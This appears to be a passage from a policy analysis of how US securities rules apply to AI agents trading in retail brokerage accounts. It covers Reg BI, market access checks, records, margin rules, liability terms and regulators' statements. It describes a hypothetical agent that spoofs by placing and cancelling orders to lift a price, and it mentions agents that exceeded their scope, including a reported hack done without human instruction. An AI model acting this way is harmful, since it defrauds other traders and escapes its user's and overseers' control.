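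Firms objected partly to the proposal's scope. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2023) pointed out that "covered technology" went far beyond what most people would call predictive analytics, and that the rule would apply whenever a firm used it to engage or communicate with an investor. Firms also complained that the proposal overlapped with existing rules, and a lawyer quoted in InvestmentNews' *Concerns percolate about how SEC’s AI proposal aligns with Reg BI* (2023) called it an "additive regime" on top of the current one. Reg BI lets a broker address many conflicts by disclosing and reducing them, but according to Mondaq's *Broker-Dealers and Advisers Beware* (2023), that would often not have been enough under the proposal.

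This last objection has some merit, because a broker would have faced a stricter standard when software nudged a customer than when an employee recommended a share to her over the phone. Dechert's *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI* noted that the SEC relied largely on theoretical or potential uses of the technology. That objection is weaker three years later, now that customers of several brokers can let a language model trade for them.

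The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025 along with 13 others. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group that had objected to the compliance burden, welcomed the decision, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. The SEC does not intend to finish the rule, according to its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025). Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* (2025) explains that any further attempt must begin with a new proposal and another round of public comment.

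The rule would probably not have helped Dana. Her broker did not use the chatbot to communicate with her, and she lost money because the model misjudged "moderate", not because anyone had a conflict of interest. The rule would have mattered more for agents inside a broker's app. The broker would have had to find out whether its agent encouraged trades that mainly benefited the broker, even if no one had proved that the agent made a recommendation.

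### Is the account itself a recommendation?

Brokers can argue that they provide only a connection. Dana chose the chatbot, wrote the instruction and moved the money, and Reg BI does not apply to self-directed trades. If brokers had to answer for every order a customer's software sent, they would also have to judge strategies they had not designed, often without knowing what the customer had asked for. This argument is good for the chip maker trade but much weaker for how Dana came to have an agentic account.

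Critics could reply that the broker designed this type of account for delegated trading and then urged customers to open one. The SEC included account recommendations in Reg BI because an account is a method of trading that can greatly affect a customer's costs and returns. That reason applies at least as strongly to an account in which software makes the decisions. Robinhood also announced at launch that it would release AI products for "the everyday investor, not just those who consider themselves experts", which makes it harder to claim that the accounts are only for knowledgeable investors.

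Advertising is the weak point in the critics' argument. Brokers advertise retirement accounts and options trading to everyone, and regulators don't treat each advertisement as advice to each person who sees it. In an example from the SEC staff, a broker does not make a recommendation when he describes his services to someone at a dinner party, hands her a business card and asks her to call. Robinhood's product page invites readers to scan a code and get started, but it addresses the general public and warns that the product may not be appropriate for all investors.

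The NASD cautioned, however, that a broker might take on suitability duties even by urging a large group of customers to invest in a security. The argument for those duties is much stronger when the broker uses what it knows about a customer. Suppose Dana had $10,000 in cash, and the broker's app notified her that an agent could invest it. That would be a targeted suggestion to open an agentic account, and probably a recommendation.

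The broker would then have needed a reasonable basis to believe such an account was in her best interest. It would have had to know something about her finances, her experience and how much she could afford to lose. Robinhood's published entry conditions include no check on any of this. Interactive Brokers' trial period shows only that the customer has used an agent, not whether she can afford the losses its mistakes could cause.

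Even so, the broker would owe Dana a duty of care only for its advice to open the account, not for what the agent bought later. The broker could also point out that it had confined the agent to money she chose to deposit. Reg BI would cover the purchase of the chip maker's stock only if the choice of that company counted as the broker's own, which is plausible for an agent in the broker's app but not for the chatbot Dana brought with her.

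## Which market rules apply to orders an agent places?

A broker has duties when it handles an order, even if it recommended nothing. Several rules apply to every order, whether a customer, an employee or a chatbot decided on it. Most of these rules protect the market and the broker more than the customer, and Dana's $6,000 purchase would probably have complied with all of them.

### Checks before an order reaches the market

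The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, to stop brokers from letting customers send orders to an exchange unchecked. The agency's staff confirmed in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that the checks apply to all orders, including those that a computer generates. The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls of four main kinds:

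- Credit: the broker must reject an order that would take the customer over a limit set in advance.
- Errors: it must reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, and orders that look like duplicates.
- Legal conditions: it must reject orders that would break a rule on entry, such as an order during a trading halt.
- Access: it must restrict its trading systems to people and accounts that it has approved.

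The broker must control these checks itself and apply them before sending the order. It may not send a faulty order and then try to cancel it. Its chief executive must certify the system every year.

Dana paid cash, so her purchase exposed the broker to almost no credit risk, and $6,000 is an ordinary amount to spend on a large company's shares. The rule also provides for finer credit limits by sector or security "where appropriate", but their purpose is to contain the broker's own exposure. The rule does not oblige the broker to stop a customer from putting 60% of her money in one company.

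The checks would be more useful against a malfunction. If an agent got stuck in a loop and sent the same $500 order twelve times in a minute, the broker's duplicate check should stop most of them. The SEC also expects brokers to base credit limits partly on a customer's trading patterns and to keep those limits under review, so a broker has reason to revisit the limit when someone who traded twice a month connects an agent that trades every hour. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* page lists firms that set their limits at unreasonable levels, or missed excessive messages from one customer because they checked each connection separately.

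The rule applies only to the broker that has access to the exchange or trading system. If Dana's broker reached exchanges solely through a larger firm, the larger firm would have to run the checks, and its credit limit would apply to her broker as a whole, not to her. According to the SEC staff, a broker need not count orders it sends to an off-exchange trading firm towards the limit. Retail brokers send many of their orders to such firms.

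### What the broker must supervise

FINRA Rule 3110 requires a broker to have written procedures for supervising the types of business it does and its "associated persons", who are broadly the people who work for the firm or control it. Agentic accounts are a type of business, so the broker needs procedures for them covering, for example, who watches for malfunctions and who may cut off an agent. But the broker does not have to review which shares a customer's chatbot chooses, because the chatbot is not an associated person.

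FINRA's *Types of AI Agents* (2026) states that its rules continue to apply when member firms use generative AI in their businesses. On 7 December, in its oversight report for 2027, FINRA suggested that AI agents have narrow access to a firm's systems and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems, as Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. FINRA also suggested detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down.

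The suggestion about trading systems appears to concern agents that firms use themselves, though an agent that a broker supplies inside its own app is harder to separate from the firm's own use of AI. If the suggestion applied to customers' agents, it would rule out the product that Robinhood and others offer. But FINRA (2025) stated in the previous edition that the report creates no new requirements.

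### Guidance for firms that use algorithms

FINRA's main guidance on algorithmic trading, in which a computer decides details of an order such as its timing or size, is Regulatory Notice 15-09 of March 2015. *FINRA Provides Guidance on Effective Supervision and Control Practices* (Rockas, 2015) groups the notice's suggestions into five areas: risk assessment, software development, testing, trading systems and compliance. A firm might test new code away from the live market, launch it on a small scale, archive old versions and keep a way to disable it quickly. It should also write a plain summary of each strategy so that compliance staff can understand it without reading the code.

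The notice is for member firms that run algorithmic strategies, and Dana could not follow much of its guidance. She can start with a small deposit and disconnect the agent, but she cannot archive a model that its developer may replace next month, and an instruction like "invest in AI but keep the risk moderate" is a poor summary of a strategy.

FINRA also requires certain people who build trading algorithms to register as securities traders and pass an examination. The rule, which the SEC (2016) approved, covers the people primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy, and those who supervise that work day to day. It defines such a strategy as an automated system that generates or routes orders. The definition does not cover systems that only pass on complete orders, or software that recommends a portfolio but cannot turn it into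 orders.

Dana's chatbot met this definition once she connected it to her account. The registration rule still does not apply, because it covers only associated persons of a member firm. Dana is a customer, and the engineers who built the model work for a company that FINRA does not regulate. The rule would also not cover a customer who wrote her own trading program. India, by contrast, has a scheme that covers retail customers' algorithms.

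| System | Does it generate orders? | Who must register? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that only suggests a portfolio | No | Nobody |
| Customer's chatbot, connected to her account | Yes | Nobody, unless the broker is treated as employing it |
| Agent in the broker's app, on an outside model | Yes | If the broker employs it, the person who monitors it and anyone on staff who leads its design or significant changes |
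| Broker's own trading program | Yes | The lead designer and developer, and whoever supervises them |

A firm is responsible for any algorithm it employs, even if another company built it. It is untested whether a broker "employs" an agent that it offers in its app but that the customer instructs. If it does, model updates would be hard to classify. FINRA generally treats a change to the index that a strategy follows as a significant modification, and a new model could change far more than the index. But if the developer alone made the update, nobody at the broker would have modified anything.

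The registration rule is meant to ensure that someone understands both the strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the product complies with the law. No one fills that role for Dana's agent. She knows what she wanted and the developer knows how the model works, but neither has checked whether the way the model works matches what she wanted.

### Best execution

FINRA Rule 5310 requires a broker to use reasonable diligence to find the best market for an order, so that the customer gets as favourable a price as conditions allow. The duty is the same whether Dana or her agent places the order.

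Best execution matters more to customers whose agents trade often. If the chip maker's shares cost $100, her agent bought 60 of them, and a price five cents worse per share would have cost her $3. An agent that bought and sold $10,000 of those shares every trading day would lose $10 a day to the same five cents, or about $2,500 a year. Best execution does not correct the agent's choice of order, though. Even a diligent broker may get a bad price on an order to buy a thinly traded share at whatever price is available.

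### Are the customer's prompts records?

SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep the communications they send and receive about their business, generally for at least three years. Saurack's *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) reports that, as of July, neither the SEC nor FINRA had said whether AI prompts and outputs count as such communications. Lawyers mostly discuss prompts written by a firm's employees. Business Law Today's *AI Prompts and Responses* presents the case against keeping them, which is that a prompt is more like a search query or a spreadsheet command than a message to another person, and may not concern the firm's "business as such".

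Those arguments are weaker for Dana's prompt, which determined how $10,000 was invested. The bigger obstacle is that she sent it to the AI developer, so a broker that receives only a ticker symbol and a quantity has no prompt to keep. If the broker does obtain the prompt, as Robinhood's promise to review what customers asked for implies, there is a good case for treating it as a record, because it is very close to a customer's trading instruction. The case is stronger for a prompt typed into the broker's own app.

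The rule also requires brokers to keep powers of attorney and other evidence of "any discretionary authority given in respect of any account", as FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations* sets out. That wording is not limited to authority given to the broker's own staff, so it probably covers the page on which Dana authorised the agent. It might also cover the prompt, because the prompt set the limits of what the agent was supposed to do.

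Saurack reports that legal advisers are telling firms to keep prompts and outputs without waiting for a ruling. If Dana's broker does not have her prompts and outputs, the only copy may be in her chat history.

### Day trading in small accounts

A margin account lets a customer borrow from her broker. Until this year, a customer who made four or more day trades in such an account within five business days generally counted as a "pattern day trader" and needed at least $25,000 in the account. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-10* (2026) abolished both the label and the minimum from 4 June, eight days after Robinhood launched its agentic accounts. Brokers may phase in the change until 20 October 2027, so some customers may still face the old limits.

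The new test is based on the "intraday margin deficit", which is broadly the largest amount by which the money in the account falls short of the margin its positions require during the day. Suppose Dana had $10,000 in a margin account, and the requirement was 25% of the value of her shares. If her agent bought $48,000 of shares at ten in the morning, she would need $12,000, so she would have a $2,000 deficit even if the agent sold everything before lunch. A 5% fall in the shares before the agent sold them would cost her $2,400, as much as the chip maker's 40% fall did.

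A broker may monitor accounts in real time and block such a purchase, but FINRA also lets it make one calculation a day. If that calculation shows a deficit, the broker must require the customer to cover it as promptly as possible. If she makes a practice of not covering deficits promptly, and has not covered one after five business days, the broker must prevent her from borrowing more or adding to short positions for 90 days or until she covers it. Small deficits, which for Dana means up to $500 (5% of her account), do not count towards such a practice.

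FINRA acted after customers and firms complained that the old rule was restrictive and unnecessary. The minimum did shut less wealthy customers out of a strategy open to others. It also incidentally stopped an agent from day trading with borrowed money in an account like Dana's, which an agent can now do unless her broker sets its own limit. The change will not affect most agentic accounts. Robinhood's average balance of roughly $1,250 is below the $2,000 a customer generally needs to borrow, and Interactive Brokers bans borrowing in its AI Partition.

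The law firm King & Spalding notes that, after the change, firms that promote day trading must still follow separate rules on approving accounts and disclosing risks. A broker that advertised agents as day traders might have to follow these rules too.

### An agent that places and cancels orders

Suppose Dana's account also holds 500 shares, priced at $5 each, in a thinly traded company, and she tells her agent to sell them for as much as it can. The agent enters an order to buy 1,000 shares at $4.98. Other traders see the demand and raise their bids to $5.05. The agent sells Dana's 500 shares at that price, making her an extra $25, and cancels its buy order. It then does the same with other small holdings several times a week.

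A human trader who did this on purpose would be spoofing, which is placing orders to mislead other traders while intending to cancel them. But most cancelled orders are lawful. An agent trying to buy the 1,000 shares might cancel and replace its order every time the price moved, and the messages reaching the exchange could look much the same. The law therefore distinguishes the two by intent.

In commodity markets, a federal statute defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. For shares, the SEC relies on broader bans on manipulation and fraud. The Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that investors suing under the main antifraud rule must prove scienter, an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. It applied the same requirement to the SEC four years later. Lower courts generally also accept recklessness, which means ignoring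 an obvious danger and is much more serious than carelessness.

Dana would be liable if she had told the agent to push the price up. If she had asked only for a good price, she would not have intended that, though she might become reckless if she noticed the pattern in her notifications and let the agent continue. Under Robinhood's disclosures, the customer assumes "all risk" for an agent's trades, and the Husch Blackwell lawyers on LexBlog think this suggests that she would be responsible even for legal violations. But a contract with her broker cannot substitute for an intent to push the price up.

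The developer's state of mind could matter if it saw the model spoofing in its own tests and released it anyway. Otherwise, its engineers would know nothing about these orders. If the model wrote out a plan to mislead other traders, that text would be useful evidence of what happened, but it would not make the model a defendant, because the law does not treat software as a person who can form an intent.

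The broker's position is simpler. The SEC staff note that brokers providing market access must monitor for manipulation after trades, and a regulator does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive in order to penalise a broker for failing to do so. FINRA Rule 5210 also forbids a firm to publish a quotation, or cause one to be published, unless it believes the bid or offer is genuine. A broker that ignored repeated alerts about Dana's agent would struggle to show that it believed this. But a broker sees only its own customers' orders, so an agent that bid at one broker and sold at another would be harder to catch.

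So far, lawyers have mostly described the problem rather than solved it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, has consistently held firms responsible for their trading algorithms, but lawyers writing on LexBlog think it is unclear how those cases apply to a system that places and withdraws orders by its own logic. They suggest that the CFTC could settle this through guidance or enforcement, or that Congress could address it directly. Hall wrote *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* after OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction. He asks whether anything could substitute for scienter, the legal requirement of a culpable state of mind, when no person is behind a financial crime.

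One possible standard is negligence, which is already enough for the SEC under parts of the law on fraud in the sale of securities. It would let regulators act against a customer who should have known what her agent was doing, but it would also expose ordinary people to fraud charges for failing to supervise software they do not understand. Relying on brokers' surveillance seems better for retail accounts, because a broker can cut off the agent without determining what anyone intended.

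### Herding

Thousands of agents could each trade lawfully and still disrupt the market if they all made the same trade. Most of the brokers' products support Claude, and many agents read the same news. If a headline led most agents to sell the same stock within a minute, the price could fall further than the news justified, and the fall could prompt more selling.

In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) models how this might happen. The model links a market's stability to how varied its agents are, how directly their decisions turn into orders, and how many of them depend on the same suppliers. In Gong's view, these factors matter more than how intelligent the AI models are. The model is theoretical and does not show that the problem is occurring. The paper's empirical part studies how share prices responded to announcements about AI agents, and Gong states that it does not validate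 the full model.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether AI agents will trade alike. The agents in Wang's replay of the 2020 crash sold heavily as prices fell, which could deepen a real crash if many accounts did it at once. Ross and Lo found that models rely heavily on a client's stated risk tolerance, which suggests that similar prompts will produce similar portfolios. But AI agents followed the crowd less than people did in the Federal Reserve experiments, and Wang found that even repeated runs of one model had noticeably different returns. None of these experiments measured how agents in customers' accounts affect market prices.

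The usual reply is that retail agents are too few to matter, which is clearly true today for the market as a whole. Robinhood's $1.6 billion of agentic trading over about four months is roughly $20 million per trading day, while Americans trade hundreds of billions of dollars of shares daily. Robinhood told The Information that some customers use agents mainly for research, and others set different agents against each other to compare results.

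That reply is weaker for small companies. One of Robinhood's sample prompts asks for a portfolio of "little-known tickers". If 2,000 customers, or 1% of those with agentic accounts, used that prompt and their agents each put $500 into the same company, they would buy $1 million of its shares. That could move the price sharply if only $2 million of the shares normally traded in a day. The market access rule would not prevent this, because a broker's size and credit checks generally apply to one customer's orders, and each of these orders would be tiny.

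### What trading firms will pay for agents' orders

Herding could also affect how brokers make money. Robinhood charges no commission on shares and earns payment for order flow instead. According to The Information, the amount depends on what a trading firm expects to earn from filling an order. These firms do best when an order is little help in predicting the price, which is usually true of retail customers' orders.

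Agents could raise or lower what trading firms pay for retail orders. If agents react to news faster than people do, their orders will more often come just before a price move, and firms will pay less for them. Firms might pay more, at the customers' expense, if the agents' strategies are easy to anticipate, for example because they all respond to a headline in the same way. According to The Information, it is too early for the firms to tell.

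Lower payments might not hurt Robinhood, because agents may add enough trades to make up the difference, and customers or AI providers pay to run outside models. Robinhood's executives have said that they focus on attracting active traders and gaining market share rather than maximising revenue from each trade. The broker therefore has a reason to welcome agents that trade often, even when a customer would do better with one that rarely trades. Best execution protects the customer on the price of each order, but it does not limit how many orders the agent places.

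## What have the SEC and FINRA said about customers' own agents?

The SEC and FINRA both made several statements about AI agents in 2026, but nearly all concern agents that regulated firms use in their own business. None of the main statements explains who is responsible when a customer like Dana connects her own chatbot and it makes a bad trading decision.

These statements also have little legal weight. Staff documents don't bind anyone. The SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026), for example, carries a disclaimer that it has no legal force and that the Commission has neither approved nor disapproved it. A commissioner's speech expresses only that commissioner's views. Brokers still pay attention to such statements because they indicate what an examiner is likely to ask about. Brokers must obey SEC and FINRA rules, but the rules on recommendations, supervision and market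 access all predate chatbots that trade.

### Early statements about firms' agents

FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its oversight report of 9 December 2025, describes AI agents as systems that perform tasks "on behalf of a user". That description fits Dana's chatbot, and several of the risks FINRA lists also apply to it. An agent may go beyond what its user intended, its reasoning may be hard to trace afterwards, and a general-purpose agent may know too little about a specialised field.

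But FINRA addressed its suggestions to firms developing agents. It asked them to consider how to limit what an agent can do, where a person should check its work, and how to track its actions. For generative AI in general, it also suggested keeping records of prompts, outputs and the model version used. A broker that kept these records for customers' agents would have most of the evidence it needed to settle a dispute like Dana's.

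Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) argues that a firm's duties change substantially once an AI system can act as well as produce text. FINRA says its 2026 report creates no new requirements. Both can be right, because the same supervision rule requires different procedures when a firm lets software act.

Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, sorted the agents that member firms were exploring into six types in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post of 27 January 2026. One type, the "trade execution agent", analyses the market, devises a strategy and carries out trades with varying amounts of human oversight. Dana's agent does much the same, but Ruppert was reporting on conversations with firms about their own use of agents. FINRA therefore recognised trading agents as a category before most brokers let customers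 connect one.

Brian Daly, director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management, has said more about advisers' use of AI than any other official at the agency. On 8 January he told a meeting of New York lawyers that advisers could use AI to help decide how to vote clients' shares. But he said that models that can carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). If the SEC's staff took the same view of trading, that would support the Robinhood executive's belief that registered advisers may not put an agent in charge of clients' money, though Dana could still put one in charge of her own.

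Daly came closer to Dana's case in a speech on 3 February to the board of the Investment Company Institute, a trade group for fund companies. According to Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026), he acknowledged that it was unsettled whether AI tools could count as investment advice or require registration, and who would be responsible for the information they generate. Cadwalader's *Regulatory Developments in Digital Finance, February 2026* (2026) reports that he asked the industry how securities law should treat AI.

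The same speech gave reason to doubt that answers would come quickly. Daly quoted questions that the SEC's general counsel had raised in 2005, such as whether a firm can deliver a document to investors by posting it online. MFDF's *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI* (2026) notes that the SEC still had no comprehensive policy on electronic delivery 21 years later.

By October the director was telling advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026), a guide for financial advisers. That is reasonable advice for a registered adviser, which knows it owes a fiduciary duty and can work out what the duty requires, but it is much less useful to a chatbot's developer, which first needs to know whether it owes the duty.

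### Atkins on the tools that firms deploy

SEC chairman Paul Atkins gave a fuller account of the agency's approach in May, in a speech with a section on "AI & Agentic Finance". He thought it was a mistake to treat AI as so new that it needs an entirely new regulatory regime, and compared it with the telegraph, the ticker tape and the electronic order book. He accepted that opaque models make it harder to see how decisions are made and who makes them, and that errors could spread quickly through widely used tools. He said the SEC would not dictate which models firms use, but that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". They must also tell investors how they use those tools.

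It is unclear who deployed Dana's agent. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) argues that Atkins's principle resolves the easy case, in which a broker builds and supplies the agent, but not the case in which a broker, a developer and a customer each contribute a part. Robinhood would struggle to deny that it deployed the agent inside its own app. But Dana's developer runs her model, her broker wrote the functions it uses, and Dana connected the two and told the agent to invest. If deploying an agent means connecting it to an account, Dana, who is not a firm, deployed it herself.

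Atkins also described how he thinks the SEC should handle new technology. In the late 1990s it let electronic trading systems develop for several years under no-action letters, in which staff say they will not recommend enforcement if a firm does what it has described. The SEC then wrote a rule designed for them. He said staff were now doing something similar for blockchain markets and named four areas, all concerning blockchain, where the Commission should consider new rules or clarification. He proposed nothing comparable for AI agents. The closest equivalent is the April 2026 staff statement on crypto trading interfaces, which would not cover Dana's agent.

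### Thirteen questions from Congress

Seven House Democrats wrote to Atkins on 23 June, less than four weeks after Robinhood's launch. Three of them, Bill Foster, Brad Sherman and Stephen Lynch, are the senior Democrats on subcommittees that deal with finance. In the letter, which the Office of Rep. Foster (2026) published, they accepted that agents might help people make better decisions. But they were concerned that brokers disclaim any control or supervision of the agents, and that AI developers operate largely outside securities regulation. They encouraged the SEC to revisit the issues behind its withdrawn 2023 proposal on predictive technology, and asked 13 questions. Existing law answers some of them in part:

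| Subject | What the members asked | What existing law answers |
|---|---|---|
| The launches | Did the SEC consult brokers and AI firms beforehand, or give anyone formal approval or relief? | Nothing; this is a question of fact for the SEC |
| Safeguards | Which does the SEC require or recommend? | Brokers must check orders and supervise their business, but these rules do not mention agents |
| Brokers | Does a customer's use of an outside agent reduce the broker's duties? | Supervision, order checks and best execution still apply; Reg BI applies only to a recommendation |
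| Developers | When must they register, act in the user's best interest or accept liability? | It depends largely on whether they count as advisers or brokers, which is untested |
| Models | Can they comply with securities law, and might they act on invented or planted information? | The market rules do not make a broker test a customer's chatbot |
| Customer data | What limits a developer's use or sale of it? | The SEC's customer-information rule covers brokers and advisers, not developers as such |
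| Markets | Could similar agents herd or manipulate prices? | Manipulation is illegal, but herding by itself is not |
| Authority | Does the SEC need new powers from Congress? | It has broad powers over brokers and advisers, and much narrower ones over a developer that is neither |

The SEC could answer the question about brokers fairly easily, because its staff have already explained how Reg BI applies when one firm recommends a trade and another carries it out. The question about developers is much harder, because an answer would affect every chatbot that discusses shares, whether or not it can trade. The question about data is more pressing than it may look, since a chatbot connected to Robinhood can read all the customer's accounts there.

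The members requested written answers by 31 July. On 13 August, elmerdata.ai found no public response, and no statement on the chairman's page since the deadline that addressed the letter. Atkins's 7 July statement on the SEC's regulatory agenda covered crypto assets and blockchain trading but announced no rulemaking on agentic trading. One blogger's search two weeks after the deadline is weak evidence that the SEC never replied. As elmerdata.ai acknowledges, agencies often answer letters from the minority party late, privately or not at all, and these members had no power to compel a reply. But a private reply would still leave brokers, developers and customers without guidance.

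### The SEC's examination priorities

On 23 October, the SEC (2026) announced its examination priorities for fiscal year 2027. One of the eight areas is emerging technologies, including "super intelligence". The SEC uses that term because an executive order of 29 September directs federal agencies to use it for AI (Hunter, 2026), not because its view of what AI can do has changed.

None of the eight areas mentions customers' own agents. The SEC says the list is not exhaustive, so its examiners can still ask a broker about agentic accounts.

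According to Hunter, the law firm Morrison Foerster found that the examiners' AI priorities had also shifted, from the previous year's emphasis on what firms say about their AI towards protecting firms from AI-enabled threats, such as a faked voicemail from the chief executive. The earlier emphasis was probably more useful to people who trade through agents, because it would have led examiners to check whether a broker had exaggerated what the agent in its app can do.

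Another item on the examiners' list could matter more to Dana. Almazora (2026), in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*, reports that Reg BI reviews will look at recommendations about which type of account to open and whether brokers consider alternatives and costs. The examiners probably have retirement rollovers and advisory accounts in mind. But if a broker had used what it knew about Dana's savings to urge her to open an agentic account, that would also be a recommendation about which type of account to open.

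The SEC also plans to use AI in its own examinations. The law firm Proskauer, which Hunter quotes, thinks that examiners with these tools "may simply find more". The tools might be useful for examining agentic trading, which can leave long records of prompts and orders that a person would be slow to read. The SEC wants AI to supplement its examiners' judgment rather than replace it, and Daly gave investment advisers similar advice in January.

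The SEC scheduled a public roundtable on AI and machine-readable data for 9 November to inform possible future action, according to AiSeek's *SEC sets November 9 roundtable on machine-readable data and Super Intelligence* (2026). Any new rule would come from a Commission with two members instead of the usual five. Hester Peirce's resignation, effective 2 October, left only Atkins and Mark Uyeda, both Republicans, as Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports. A speech by Atkins is not a Commission decision, but it is now a better guide than usual to what the Commission will do.

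### FINRA's 2027 report

A quarter of FINRA's member firms have reported using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier, according to Almazora's account of FINRA's 7 December oversight report. FINRA warned that agents working with little or no human validation are risky whatever their purpose. They can go beyond their intended scope, and one invented fact can lead to further errors.

FINRA's suggestion to keep agents out of trading systems was probably not aimed at brokers that sell that access. An employee's agent in a firm's trading system might be able to reach thousands of customers' accounts, while Dana's agent can trade in only one. In the January post, Ruppert also listed trade execution among the jobs that firms were exploring for agents, and did not tell them to stop. FINRA offered the restriction as a suggested practice, not a ban.

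Still, the reasons for caution apply just as much to Dana's agent. FINRA's other suggestions suit customers' agents well, and a broker could adopt them without abandoning the product. Robinhood could narrow an agent's access to one account, for example, as Interactive Brokers does. Its promise to review customers' instructions suggests it already keeps some of the activity logs FINRA wants. FINRA also suggests clear authority to shut an agent down. Customers can disconnect theirs, but the brokers' public pages give less detail about when the broker itself would intervene.

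FINRA also reported a notable increase in account takeovers, in which criminals use stolen logins to hijack customers' accounts. It did not link this to AI agents, but a connected chatbot gives criminals another way into a brokerage account. Someone who broke into Dana's chatbot account could place trades through the existing connection without knowing her broker password, and in autonomous mode nobody would have to confirm them.

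### How the statements compare

In date order, the main statements by the two regulators are these:

| Date | Statement | Legal status | Whose agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | FINRA, oversight report for 2026 | Observations; no new requirements | Firms' |
| 8 January 2026 | Daly on shareholder voting | Speech | Advisers' |
| 27 January 2026 | Ruppert on types of agent | Observations; no new requirements | Firms' |
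| 3 February 2026 | Daly on investment management | Speech | Mainly firms'; left registration of AI tools open |
| 13 April 2026 | SEC staff on crypto trading interfaces | Staff view; no legal force | Customers' software, but only for crypto and without discretion |
| May 2026 | Atkins on AI and agentic finance | Speech | Those that firms deploy |
| 23 October 2026 | SEC, examination priorities for 2027 | Staff view | Not specified |
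| 7 December 2026 | FINRA, oversight report for 2027 | Suggested practices | Apparently firms' |

FINRA, the SEC and the state regulators' association NASAA warned investors about AI in a joint alert in January 2024, but the alert was about investment fraud and came two years before brokers offered these connections. NASAA's 2016 brief on auto-trading is closer to Dana's situation, though it concerned a strategy run by an identifiable person.

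### Neutrality or a gap?

FINRA calls its rules technologically neutral, and Atkins takes a similar position. On this view, the regulators have said about as much as they should. The NASD applied existing rules to online trading in 2001 without waiting for a new law. The products are changing so quickly that a detailed rule written in June might have been out of date by the autumn. Few investors use agents so far, so regulators can learn from their experience before many people's savings are at stake.

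Critics can reply that neutral rules work only if a regulated firm is doing the regulated job, and there may be no such firm when Dana's own chatbot picks a share. FINRA says its rules still apply when member firms use AI, but Dana is not a member firm. The longer regulators wait, elmerdata.ai argues, the more product teams and the lawyers who write terms of service will supply the answers. Brokers' terms already place the risk of an agent's trades on the customer.

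The critics are right about outside chatbots, though neutrality works reasonably well for an agent that a broker supplies. Regulators could deal with outside chatbots without abandoning neutrality. The SEC could say whether a developer is an adviser when its product picks shares for a paying customer, without writing any rule about AI. Its staff did much the same in 1987, when they explained how the Advisers Act applied to financial planners and athletes' agents.

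## Who bears the loss when an agent trades badly?

The SEC and FINRA have not said who is responsible when a customer's own agent makes a bad trade, so the analysis starts with the contracts. Dana's contracts with her broker and with the chatbot's developer both assign the $2,400 loss to her. Some of those terms may be unenforceable, but to recover anything she would still have to show that one of the companies broke a duty it owed her, and spend less than the claim is worth doing so.

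### Brokers' terms

Robinhood tells customers who use an agent to place orders that "all investment decisions are yours". It accepts no responsibility for losses from those decisions and expects customers to monitor the account and make sure the agent is working as they intended.

Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* sets similar terms for approval mode. The company warns that a draft may not "reflect what you wish to do" and makes the customer responsible for reviewing it, editing it and deciding whether to submit it. That is reasonable when the customer sees every order. The firm's general contract fits an autonomous agent less well. In a 2023 copy of the *IB LLC Margin Account Agreement*, the client agrees that any order is "solely Client's own decision" and rests on her own evaluation of her finances and objectives, but Dana never evaluated the chip maker.

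Brokers typically put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Finder reviewed the disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull in August and found that all five do this. Even clients of Coinbase's registered adviser assume full responsibility for their own trading.

### Developers' terms

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what an agent does on their behalf and for supervising it. If a transaction goes wrong, the user must promptly raise the error with "the relevant financial institution". For a Robinhood customer, that institution is Robinhood, which has already disclaimed responsibility for the agent's decisions.

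People who connect ChatGPT to Robinhood may take on more responsibility than they realise. Robinhood instructs them to turn on ChatGPT's Developer Mode and create an app that contains the broker's link. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) cover connectors made this way, and its service terms require whoever adds a custom app to ensure that the app and the service behind it comply. Read literally, these terms make the customer responsible for ensuring that Robinhood's software follows OpenAI's rules, though a court seems very unlikely to hold an ordinary customer to that.

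Both developers also cap what they will pay. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's consumer terms compare as follows:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on liability | The last 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | The last six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Cap on a $20 monthly plan | $240 | $120 |
| Where to bring a claim | Arbitration after 60 days of informal talks, or small claims court | State or federal courts in San Francisco |
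| Group claims | No class actions; similar arbitration claims go forward in batches of up to 50 | No class-action waiver |

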